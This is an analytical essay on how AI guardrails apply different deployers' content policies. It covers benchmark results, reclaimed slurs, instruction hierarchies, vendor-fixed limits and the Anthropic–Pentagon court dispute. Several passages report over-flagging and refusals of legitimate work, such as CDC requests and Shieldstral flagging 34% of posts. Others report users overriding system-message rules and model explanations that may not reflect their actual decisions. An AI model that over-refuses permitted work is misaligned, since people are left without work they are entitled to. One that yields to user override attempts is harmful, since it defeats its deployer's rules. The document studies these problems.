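A small performance gap between deployers isn't enough to make a guardrail good, because one that flags content at random treats both equally and is useless to both. An evaluation should also count misses and wrong flags separately, since the school and the charity weigh these errors differently.

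Testing this directly would take a few hundred chatbot answers about sex and family, two opposing policies, and people from each kind of organisation to label the answers. The benchmarks researchers published in 2026 had other purposes, but they partly measure the same thing.

### Five policies for the same images

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether image guardrails can switch between very different policies. Its benchmark, SafeEditBench, contains 62 pairs of images. Each pair has a harmful picture from an existing test set and a harmless version made with Google's image editor, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. Google's Gemini model wrote five policies, and human annotators labelled the pairs under each one.

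- *L1* permits nearly all expression, however offensive. It forbids a few things such as credible threats and fraud, and none of the images breaks it.
- *L2* permits sexually suggestive pictures but forbids extreme gore and the glorification of self-harm.
- *L3* resembles an ordinary social media policy. It forbids pornography but permits Michelangelo's *David*.
- *L4* suits a collectivist state. It forbids health advice that the state hasn't approved and pictures that flaunt wealth.
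- *L5* suits a theocracy. It forbids kissing, nude statues, lottery tickets and dancing that sways the hips.

The L1 column below shows accuracy, because there are no violations to catch. The other columns show F1 scores.

| Model | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no extra training | 47 | 21 | 37 | 71 | 70 |
| The same model trained on L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
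| The same model trained on L4 | 63 | 15 | 41 | 74 | 58 |
| The same model trained on L5 | 41 | 19 | 41 | 73 | 84 |
| GLM-4V-9B | 0 | 15 | 28 | 68 | 73 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 16 | 14 | 33 | 66 | 52 |
| Llama Guard | 100 | 0 | 0 | 42 | 0 |

Piao and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that models do well under L3 and L4, which the researchers regard as conventional, and badly under the extremes. That pattern would be good evidence of a mainstream bias, but the untrained Qwen model scores 37 on the ordinary social media policy and 70 on the theocratic one. L4 also isn't a mainstream policy in most countries.

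The scores also depend heavily on how many images break each policy. If a share *u* of the images are violations, a guardrail that flags every image gets:

F1 = 2*u* / (1 + *u*)

Under L5, 59% of the images are violations, so flagging every image scores 74, which beats the untrained model's 70. If only 10% were violations, flagging every image would score 18. So the high scores under L5 don't show that the models can apply a religious policy, and low scores under L2 and L3 don't show that they are biased against more permissive ones.

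Under L1, a policy that permits every picture in the set, the untrained model still flagged 53% of them, QwenGuard flagged 84% and GLM flagged them all. About half of the pictures are unedited originals, so the Qwen model may have been flagging those regardless of the policy. All three models would work poorly for a forum that believes adults should see whatever they like. Llama Guard's perfect score under L1 isn't reassuring, because it also caught no violations under L2, L3 or L5.

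The model trained on L1 failed completely on the other policies because it had learned to answer "safe", the correct answer to every example in its training. Its failure is weak evidence about morality. Training on L5 did much less damage elsewhere, lowering accuracy on L1 from 47% to 41% and slightly raising the scores on L3 and L4. Training on L4 was more clearly harmful, lowering the score on L5 from 70 to 58. A toolmaker that trains on one deployer's policy can therefore make the guardrail worse for another, though not always by much.

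The test is small, and one image changes the accuracy on L1 by nearly a percentage point.

### Does the verdict change when the policy does?

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that avoids most of these problems. It pairs each of 265 images with about seven or eight sets of rules, drawn from settings such as family platforms, medical teaching, journalism and gaming. For 262 images, the right verdict was "block" under some sets of rules and "allow" under others. An anatomical photograph, for example, might be acceptable in a medical course but not on a strict family platform.

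Three AI models first recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed nudity and whether the setting was medical. Fixed rules then converted those facts into a verdict for each policy, so any change in the right verdict for an image came from the policy.

The *Policy Shift Score* uses pairs of checks in which the same image has opposite right answers under different policies. A guardrail gets credit for a pair only if it answers both checks correctly, so one that ignores the policy scores 0 and one that guesses at random scores about 25.

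| System | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 39.2 | 9.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

The existing guardrails did worse than chance because they usually gave an image the same verdict under both policies. People who took the test blind got 88% to 90% of the verdicts right, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the guardrails' results. A long policy may be hard enough to make a model default to its usual verdict, but that verdict still favours one deployer over another.

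Some guardrails flag far more images than others. Roughly half the images in the test should be blocked, so the scores imply that GuardReasoner flags about two-thirds of all the images, which suits a strict deployer, and Llama Guard 4 flags about a tenth, which suits a lenient one. These guardrails don't seem to share one moral outlook, but each has a built-in tendency to be strict or lenient that a written policy hardly changes.

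The Policy Shift Score also doesn't distinguish a bias towards caution from a moral bias in a narrower sense. A guardrail that flags too many pictures of all kinds is biased towards caution, while one that flags kisses between men but passes kisses between men and women has the narrower moral bias.

### Long policies and unfamiliar ideas

Real policies have many rules that interact. The school might forbid explanations of contraception but make an exception for a pupil who says someone has assaulted her. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on this kind of policy, using 1,000 conversations about subjects such as privacy, fraud and sexual content. Each conversation came with three policies of increasing difficulty, and the model had to name every rule the conversation broke.

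The easiest policies have about 16 rules each. The middle level adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29. The hardest level has about 33 and rewrites the rules using an invented framework with its own concepts, so a model can't rely on what it has already learned about safety.

The table shows how often each system named exactly the right set of rules.

| System | Separate rules | With exceptions | Invented framework |
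|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

GPT-5.5 scored highest overall on the benchmark's main measure, which gives credit for near misses. Requiring an exact match makes its errors look worse than they are, because conversations break between five and seven rules on average and a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong. Of all the rules that GPT-5.5 named or should have named, it missed or wrongly named about 10% at the easiest level, 15% at the middle one and 31% at the hardest.

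Some of those errors may be mistakes in the benchmark itself. Language models wrote the conversations and policies, and other models voted on the right answers. Human experts agreed with the models more than 90% of the time on the cases they reviewed. Even if each label had a 99% chance of being right, and mistakes were independent, there would be only a 72% chance that all 33 labels in one of the hardest policies were right.

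The fall at the hardest level mainly shows that the task is difficult. The invented concepts are unfamiliar to everyone, the policies are longer, and the frameworks don't represent any side in a moral dispute. Zhang and colleagues present the frameworks as a diagnostic tool and don't claim that real policies resemble them.

Some beliefs can still be harder to write into a policy than others. "Defamation" appears far more often in a model's training text than *lashon hara*, the term in Jewish law for damaging talk about someone, even when it is true. A Jewish school that wants to ban *lashon hara* may have to explain it at length, while a newspaper that wants to ban defamation can just use the word. Permissive policies may also be simpler. "Allow accurate health information" needs few exceptions, whereas a school that blocks the subject has to consider exceptions for biology lessons, abuse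 and emergencies.

Checking one rule at a time helps gpt-oss-safeguard handle exceptions, raising its score from 2.0% to 42.3%. But a policy with 29 rules then needs 29 checks for each conversation, so deployers with more complicated beliefs pay more.

### Words that depend on who uses them

Sometimes a model can't apply a deployer's rule even when the deployer can state it in a sentence. A forum for gay men might want to allow a slur when members use it affectionately and block it when somebody uses it as an insult. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) examined how AI systems handle reclaimed slurs. It used 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs, that members of the relevant communities had already labelled.

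The researchers tested four general-purpose models, four moderation systems and, for comparison, the older system Perspective. Most agreed with the community's labels only slightly more often than chance would predict, and sometimes less often. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only two systems did better, both after the researchers added definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory" to the instructions.

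The definitions strongly affected how models explained their verdicts. "Reclamatory", which appeared only in the expanded instructions, became one of the most common terms in explanations of why a post was *derogatory*. The models repeated the deployer's vocabulary whichever verdict they gave, so a deployer reading these explanations could easily think the model had understood its policy. OpenAI similarly warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning may not reflect the policy it received.

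Chance and Chang argue that definitions changed the explanations more than the decisions, but the decisions changed too. F1 scores rose by between 0.11 and 0.27 for four systems and fell for two others. Google's ShieldGemma improved from 0.45 to 0.64 after the researchers added a sentence stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. But the sentence lowered the scores it gave to real abuse as well as to reclaimed uses, so ShieldGemma became more lenient but not much better at telling the two apart.

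Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard work from a fixed taxonomy, so they couldn't use the definitions. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, but the test was partly unfair because WildGuard was built to judge requests to a chatbot, and the posts weren't requests.

The systems did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed. The audit doesn't show why, and with 100 posts per slur, a few different answers could change the ranking of individual systems. The task is also hard for reasons unrelated to prejudice, since the community's annotators assumed that each post's author belonged to the group, which a guardrail reading one message usually can't know. Still, if the pattern holds in current models, a forum run by Black users would get a worse guardrail than other forums even with an excellent policy, and could fairly complain of unequal treatment whatever the cause.

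### How much a deployer has to write

The policies in these benchmarks are mostly artificial. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, used real rules from the social network Bluesky and 4,000 real posts, which they labelled themselves. On a random sample of 1,000 posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 score of 0.60 when it had the full policy, while Bluesky's own moderation system scored 0.22. This is encouraging for moderation by written policy, although the sample contained only 27 violations.

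Models flagged far too many posts when they received only the names and descriptions of Bluesky's labels, about 240 words. Adding precise rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 scores by as much as 25%. The full policy is about 3,000 words long, and Meta's equivalent is more than 26,000. The school's one IT teacher is unlikely to write a policy that detailed.

OpenAI publishes ready-made policies that deployers can adapt for products teenagers use, covering subjects such as graphic sexual content, dangerous challenges and romantic roleplay. A youth club that broadly agrees with OpenAI can copy the text. The school can start from the same text, but a policy on graphic content won't block a plain explanation of contraception, so the school has to write and test that rule itself. This effort gap would exist even if the model applied both finished policies perfectly.

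Majumdar and colleagues also found that training a model specifically for safety could make it less responsive to the deployer. Llama Guard 4 and Shieldstral had both learned to moderate much more strictly than Bluesky wanted. Llama Guard 4's score rose from 0.14 to 0.24 when Bluesky's policy replaced its own, but the general-purpose model it was built from scored 0.44. Shieldstral, which Mistral designed to accept policies at run time, flagged 34% of the random posts under Bluesky's policy, while human annotators found violations in 2.7%. It scored 0.13, compared with 0.35 for the corresponding general-purpose model.

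Even a 3,000-word policy leaves questions open. One post contained a crude sexual insult to Christ. Google's Gemma 4 labelled it "intolerance" because it insulted Christians' beliefs, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 labelled it "rude" because of the language. One human reviewer thought both readings were defensible, while another preferred Gemma's. A deployer that blocks intolerance but allows rudeness would remove the post with one model and keep it with the other. Both labels were consistent with the policy, which didn't settle whether an insult to a sacred figure is an attack on believers. Whoever chose the model therefore decided that question, probably without realizing it.

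### Writing rules for a machine

Deployers also have to phrase their rules in a way the model handles well. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García et al., 2025) tested this at Spotify with 2,115 playlist requests that moderators had already labelled. GPT-4o-mini was given several versions of one policy with nearly the same meaning. It was most accurate with a version that used headings and bullet points, and least accurate with a wordy one.

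Two versions of the policy, one with altered punctuation and one with shorter sentences, had almost the same average accuracy, at 78.9% and 79.0%, but gave different verdicts on some of the same requests. If the school tidied up the punctuation in its policy, overall accuracy might stay the same while some pupils who used to get an answer no longer did, without anyone at the school intending or noticing the change.

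Palla and colleagues worry more about the long term. Since models handle clear, structured rules best, platforms may gradually replace rules that depend on context with ones the software can enforce. They compare this to the standard broadcasting code of the 1950s and 1960s, under which local American television stations had to follow mainstream norms whatever their communities were like.

For example, the school may want to block immodest answers. After weeks of inconsistent verdicts, it might settle for blocking any answer that names certain parts of the body. The guardrail would then enforce the written policy very accurately, but the policy would no longer express what the school believes. The error gap doesn't reflect this, because it is calculated by comparing the guardrail's verdicts with the policy the deployer ended up writing. Researchers would have to ask deployers what they had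 originally wanted to write.

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, expect something similar in communities where volunteers moderate. The volunteers may reword their guidelines so that the AI stops misreading them. They may also lose the skill of interpreting the rules, which they learn by arguing over hard cases. The researchers recommend using AI only to assist the people who make moderation decisions. That would suit a forum with a queue of posts to review, but a chatbot has to answer in seconds, so the school can't have a teacher check each reply.

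### Instructions that outrank the deployer's

Neumann and colleagues raise another problem, which they call the "prompt stack". A model usually receives other instructions besides the deployer's policy. The company that developed the model may have added its own, which it trains the model to put first. The deployer's instructions come next, then the end user's. The model should follow the deployer's rules only where they don't conflict with the developer's, even though the deployer seems to be writing firm rules. If a developer had told its model always to give accurate health information, the model might not follow the school's rule against explaining contraception, and the school might never see the developer's instruction.

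How serious this is depends on who runs the model. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to give system messages the highest priority, followed by developer messages and then user messages. In Mozilla.ai's framework, according to *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the deployer's policy replaces the system message, so the policy of a school that runs its own copy ranks first. If the school rents the model from a hosting company that reserves the system message for the host's rules, the school's policy ranks second. OpenAI presents this arrangement as useful because hosts and developers can each control the guardrail at their own level.

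A deployer who uses an open model avoids hidden instructions, but the model keeps whatever it learned in training. Most of the guardrails that scored below chance on the Policy Shift Score were open models. Training had built in their makers' preferences, which a deployer can't remove by editing a message.

The ranking can also fail when a user's message overrides the deployer's rules. When OpenAI tested the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model as a chatbot, the model resisted 73% of the user messages that tried to make it break the system message's rules. Pupils who learn the right phrases could sometimes get round the school's policy, but they could probably get round the charity's rules against abuse in the same way. This security weakness gives no obvious advantage to either view of sex.

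### Can training close the gap?

Optimists can reply that these are early products and that the remedy is already known. The best evidence is the model that Song and colleagues trained themselves. They began with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had a Policy Shift Score of 4.8, and trained it on pairs of checks in which the image stayed the same and the right verdict changed. One part of the training penalised the model as follows:

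penalty = max(0, *m* − (*s*_block − *s*_allow))

Here *s*_block is the model's score for "unsafe" under the policy that forbids the image, *s*_allow is its score under the policy that permits it, and *m* is a fixed margin. If the policy has no effect on the model's output, the two scores are equal and the penalty is *m*. The penalty is zero only when *s*_block exceeds *s*_allow by at least *m*. Without this term, the finished model's F1 score dropped from 76.9 to 59.2, so ordinary training on similar examples wasn't enough.

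The trained model reached a Policy Shift Score of 72.1. Training also raised its average on SafeEditBench from 48.7 to 61.7, while the best model that Piao and colleagues trained for that benchmark averaged only 49.4. Toolmakers can therefore largely correct a guardrail's failure to follow the deployer's policy, at least for images.

Song and colleagues also tested the model on policies unlike those in the first stage of its training, and its accuracy fell from 86% to 70%. On the new policies, people scored 90% and Gemini 3 Flash, without this training, scored 78%. The toolmaker's choice of training policies therefore matters much as its choice of categories did. If it trains the model on policies for family platforms, news sites and medical courses, the tool will be most accurate for deployers with similar policies. Unlike with categories, though, the toolmaker can add policies like the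 school's to the training set without taking anything away from the charity.

More computing power also helps, especially with the hardest policies. In SafePyramid, raising GPT-5.5 from low to very high reasoning effort made little difference on separate rules but added 14.5 points to its main score on the invented frameworks. When Claude Opus 4.7 used Anthropic's coding agent to work through the policies, it got exactly the right set of rules in 41.1% of the cases with exceptions, up from 33.3% without it. Companies have released stronger models since these tests, so current scores are probably higher.

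A stronger model still can't determine whether the school considers an insult to Christ intolerant or merely rude unless the school has written that down. And if a cheap model can apply the charity's policy but only an expensive one can apply the school's, the school will pay more per message to get the same error rate.

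## Which limits may a toolmaker fix for everyone?

A guardrail that applied every deployer's policy would serve a deployer who wanted a chatbot to write sexual stories about children. Few toolmakers would accept that customer, and hardly anyone thinks they should. Most companies therefore want some limits that no deployer can switch off. But the school might want every chatbot that children use to decline questions about condoms. A toolmaker needs a reason to fix the first limit for everyone and leave the second to deployers.

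### What companies fix now

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train its models, mostly asks Claude to weigh considerations case by case, but it also names some things that Claude should never do. BestHub's *Anthropic Releases New Claude Constitution* counts seven of these "hard constraints". Claude must not:

- help anyone build weapons of mass destruction;
- attack safety systems or vital infrastructure;
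- write malware;
- weaken Anthropic's oversight of its models;
- take part in killing or disempowering most of humanity;
- help anyone seize unprecedented and illegitimate control;
- generate child sexual abuse material.

ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, notes that no deployer or user can unlock help with mass-casualty weapons or sexual content involving minors.

Other companies fix fewer limits, or fix them by other means. According to Google's documentation, developers can adjust Gemini's filters for harassment, hate speech and other categories, but not its separate block on content that endangers children. Meta's licence for Llama 4, which also covers Llama Guard 4, forbids child exploitation and the development of illegal weapons. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no list of forbidden uses.

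| Where the limit sits | Example | What a deployer who dislikes it can do |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training | Claude's refusal to help make nerve gas | Use another model |
| A filter on a hosted service | Google's child-safety block | Use another host |
| A contract or licence | Meta's ban on developing illegal weapons | Refuse the terms, or break them and risk losing the licence |

The maker of a downloadable guardrail can usually fix a limit only in written terms, because a deployer who runs its own copy can ignore any verdict. Written terms can also have exceptions. For example, an archived version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lets the company agree different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. ConductAtlas reports that a reorganised policy with new provisions on weapons development took effect on 12 November 2026.

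### Where an agreed limit stops

Organisations that agree on a limit may still disagree about how far it extends. The archived policy forbids customers to "facilitate or depict child abuse of any form", which, read literally, would cover a survivor's memoir. If a toolmaker fixed a ban on all sexual content involving minors and applied it broadly, the guardrail might block the charity's answer to a fourteen-year-old who asks about condoms. The toolmaker would then be imposing the school's position on a disputed question through a rule that both organisations support.

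Weapons raise a similar problem. ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Weapons of Mass Destruction Development* reproduces a clause from before the November revision that covers biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, high-yield explosives and the precursors of all of them. Many precursors have ordinary industrial uses, so a guardrail has to separate dangerous questions about them from harmless ones. Because a miss could be catastrophic, there is reason to make the guardrail very cautious. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a wrong flag, the threshold formula gives 1/10,001, so the guardrail should block anything with more than about a 0.01% chance of being a violation. Most of the people wrongly blocked would be chemists and epidemiologists.

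Something like this may have happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the CDC's requests in 2025. The order doesn't give the subject of the requests, but questions about dangerous diseases are an obvious possibility. Anthropic then worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. The CDC could get a limit adjusted because it was an important customer. A small university laboratory with the same problem might have had to find another model.

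### Is it enough that everyone agrees?

The easiest defence of a fixed limit is that everyone accepts it. All 30 company policies in Klyman's study forbid illegal content, which gives this defence some support. But the policies show only that companies forbid the same things, and John Rawls thought that people's reasons for agreeing matter too.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls distinguishes an *overlapping consensus* from a *modus vivendi*, or truce. A truce is like a treaty between two hostile states, which each state keeps only while it would lose more than it gained by breaking it. His example is religious toleration in sixteenth-century Europe. Catholics and Protestants both thought a ruler should uphold the true faith and suppress heresy, so they tolerated each other only while neither could win.

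In an overlapping consensus, people with different religions and philosophies support the same political principles, each for their own moral reasons. One person supports religious freedom because she thinks forced faith is worthless, and another because he agrees with Mill about individuality. Neither would stop supporting it if their own side became more powerful. Rawls thought this made a consensus more stable than a truce.

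A toolmaker can borrow the test by asking whether each deployer would keep the limit if it could remove it. The school condemns the sexual abuse of children as a grave sin, and the charity condemns it because children can't consent and the harm can last all their lives. Either would keep the ban if it took over the toolmaker.

Suppose the toolmaker runs a hosted service and persuades the school and the charity to accept a rule that chatbots may explain condoms only to users over sixteen. The school would prefer a higher age and the charity a lower one, but neither can get a better deal. If religious schools grew to nine-tenths of the market, they would probably ask for eighteen or a complete ban. The rule is a compromise that depends on each side's bargaining power, so the toolmaker shouldn't present it as a shared value.

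Help with mass-casualty weapons is somewhere in between. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and their governments evidently don't think that making them is always wrong. Nearly everyone accepts the narrower rule that a chatbot shouldn't help an unknown person make one. That rule justifies a limit on products sold to the public, but it doesn't justify denying an exception to a government weapons laboratory.

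Rawls also rejected finding principles by surveying existing views and striking a balance between them. He called that "political in the wrong way", because the result would depend on who happened to be influential. A toolmaker that banned for everyone whatever most of its customers already ban would be making this mistake.

His consensus also includes only *reasonable* views, held by people willing to live with others on fair terms. Someone who wants images of child abuse doesn't agree with the ban on them. A toolmaker that defends the ban by saying "everyone agrees" is discounting that person's disagreement and needs a further reason for doing so.

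### Can the law settle it?

A toolmaker could avoid these arguments by fixing only the limits the law requires. This works well for a company whose deployers all operate in one country but badly for a framework used around the world, as China's rules for generative AI illustrate.

China's basic security requirements, first issued in February 2024, list 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
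|---|---|---|
| Violating core socialist values | 8 | Subverting state power, harming the country's image, undermining national unity, promoting terrorism |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, sex, age or occupation |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, revealing trade secrets |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Damaging someone's health, reputation or privacy |
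| Failing the needs of specialised services | 2 | Inaccurate or unreliable content |

Providers have to test their models against these risks. A model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and may refuse no more than 5% of those it should answer. A provider therefore can't pass by refusing anything that mentions politics.

Rules against many of the 31 risks, including terrorism, ethnic discrimination and invasion of privacy, would be uncontroversial almost anywhere, but the rules on state power and national unity are more contentious. An essay arguing for Taiwan's formal independence violates them, yet it is ordinary politics in Taipei. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) that the government may punish people for advocating lawbreaking only if they intend to cause imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. The International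 Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which China has signed but not ratified, permits restrictions on expression only when they are necessary for purposes such as national security or protecting other people's rights. A ban on peaceful calls for multi-party elections would be hard to justify as necessary for any such purpose.

*Brandenburg* limits the American government, not private companies, so an American toolmaker could legally apply all 31 categories. But doing so would impose one government's political restrictions on deployers with no connection to that government.

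A toolmaker could try to combine different countries' laws by blocking whatever any country forbids. Newspapers would then lose essays on Taiwan, jokes about the Thai king and anything that a blasphemy law covers. It could instead block only what every country forbids, and the list of blocked content would then be short and fairly sensible. But no law requires a deployer in Canada to follow a rule because Chile and China have it too, so the toolmaker would be relying on agreement among governments. It would still have to answer Rawls's question about whose agreement counts.

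A law gives a toolmaker a good reason to apply a limit to the deployers that law covers. A hosted service can have one set of rules for China and another for Canada. Limits trained into a model are harder to confine to one country, as the Oversight Board's tests suggest. Models in those tests refused to write flyers against the Thai king even though the requests came from Australia.

### Limits that protect everyone's standing

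A better defence starts from the purpose of neutrality, which is meant to protect people's self-determination. Patten's account already excludes people who would deny it to others. A child abused to make pictures, or people in a city attacked with a pathogen, may lose the chance to live by any values at all, which is a much greater loss than losing support for one way of life.

The argument from standing explains why the abuser's disagreement doesn't count, and it doesn't depend on what legislatures have done. A perfectionist such as Wall could reach the same limits by calling the abuser's way of life worthless, but a toolmaker that argued like this would be ranking ways of life, which the argument from standing doesn't require.

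Almost anyone can claim that their opponents deny somebody's standing. The school can say that the charity's chatbot denies parents their standing to raise their children, and the charity can say that the school denies a fourteen-year-old her standing to make decisions about her own body. If both claims justified fixed limits, the toolmaker would have to forbid chatbots from explaining condoms and also from refusing to explain them.

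Rawls gives a narrower version in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He argues that an intolerant sect has no right to complain if others suppress it, but that they should do so only when they have good reason to think their own security or liberty is in danger. Suppose a sect that thinks women shouldn't vote runs a chatbot. An essay defending that view wouldn't take away anyone's vote, but a list of registered women's home addresses, with advice on frightening them, might. The toolmaker therefore has a strong case for blocking the list for every deployer, but a weak one for blocking the essay.

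Hate speech is a harder case. Jeremy Waldron argues in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012) that posters and leaflets abusing a minority damage its members' assurance that others will treat them as equals, even when no violence follows. Ronald Dworkin replied to arguments of this kind that people must be free to oppose a law in whatever terms they choose, or the majority loses some of its right to enforce that law against them. Both cared about equal standing but reached opposite conclusions. When people who accept the same justification disagree this much about what follows from it, a toolmaker has a good reason to leave the choice to deployers.

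A toolmaker doesn't need to settle that dispute to limit practical help with killing people or abusing children. The harm is direct, and it would threaten the school and the charity equally.

### Whose list of terrorists?

The internet companies' shared database of terrorist content is a good test of how a widely accepted limit works in practice. In December 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to share *hashes* of terrorist images and videos they had removed. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file, so companies can recognise a copy without sending each other the file. In PDQ, a method for photographs that Facebook published later, each hash has 256 bits, and two pictures usually count as a match if their hashes differ in at most 31 bits. In 2017 the four companies founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which now runs the database.

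The four companies began with the most extreme material, which they thought likely to break each company's rules. Each company still chose which hashes to contribute and what to do about a match. But they needed to agree on who counts as a terrorist, and governments don't agree on that. The United States lists Hamas and Hezbollah as terrorist organisations, for example, while the United Nations does not.

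The companies settled on the UN Security Council's consolidated sanctions list. This was understandable, because the list spared them from judging armed movements themselves, and UN members have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions. But the Council's terrorism sanctions targeted al-Qaeda, Islamic State and the Taliban, so the database consisted largely of Islamist material. It gave a lot of help to a website worried about Islamic State videos but very little to a mosque worried about neo-Nazi videos.

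The companies could pass the aim and justification tests and still fail the treatment test. They could fail it just by borrowing a list made for a different problem, even if nobody thought white supremacist violence was less serious.

Civil liberties groups also complained that outsiders couldn't inspect the material behind the hashes, so they couldn't tell whether it included news reports or evidence of war crimes. A mistake by one company could also spread to all the others.

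In March 2019 a white supremacist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Although he belonged to no group on the UN list, the companies shared hashes of his video, including hashes of more than 800 visually distinct versions from Facebook. GIFCT then created a procedure for handling footage of later attacks.

GIFCT widened the database again in 2021 to cover attackers' manifestos, terrorist groups' branded publications and certain links. In July of that year, Reuters reported that the companies would also use lists from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. It said the additions would include material from neo-Nazis and the Proud Boys, an American far-right group. This made the coverage less lopsided, but it gave the five governments more influence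 over a database that companies use worldwide.

The rule for attack footage is easier to defend than either list. It applies when someone films himself killing people, whatever his cause, so supporters of opposing causes could apply it the same way. Lists of groups require a judgement about each group, and someone has to keep revising them as armed movements become political parties or governments.

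The companies had borrowed the idea of sharing hashes from the fight against child sexual abuse, where it works better. A picture of a child being abused is almost never acceptable, whatever the caption. An execution video might be propaganda on one site and evidence on another, but its hash is the same on both. So it matters that GIFCT lets each company decide how to respond to a match. A toolmaker that blocked every match for every deployer would turn a shared label into a fixed limit, and a newspaper or war-crimes archive could fairly object.

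### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the American military is over limits that the deployer rejected. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for military users permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could select and attack a target without a human decision.

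In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and domestic surveillance. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, given the consequences of a mistake. It also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing laws weren't written to address, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than the user intended. Anthropic gave moral reasons too. It told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", and Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company considers domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights.

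Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, thought that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. He told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised these concerns and would never hold a veto over his department. One of his officials, Emil Michael, wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, and cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about how the military had used Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) adds that, according to press reports in the court record, these questions concerned the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and its chief executive told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

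Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the government's position, arguing that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a system that a mission depends on. A commander has good reason to worry about this even if the vendor means well.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. In March Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite results.

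| | District court in San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Who must pose the risk under the law | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage or subvert a system | Sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |

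The different laws explain part of the conflict. Bot Mutiny reports that the appeals court had "no quarrel" with the district court's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the courts disagreed about the government's motives, which mattered because the First Amendment forbids punishing a company for its opinions. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude just before he declared it a danger, and that officials kept negotiating with the company afterwards.

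The courts also gave different weight to Anthropic's technical control over Claude. Lin found that the two disputed limits were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't enforce them through software, see the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit replied that Anthropic shapes every new version through training, and that the military can't keep using old versions forever. The court also noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

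The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but held that the law depends on what the company does, not why. Training Claude to refuse to help with nerve gas changes its function, just as training it to refuse surveillance would. On a literal reading, even a limit that almost everyone supports could therefore count as manipulation, although a Secretary is unlikely to object to that one. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, read "manipulate" as requiring deception or subversion. She thought Congress hadn't meant the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions.

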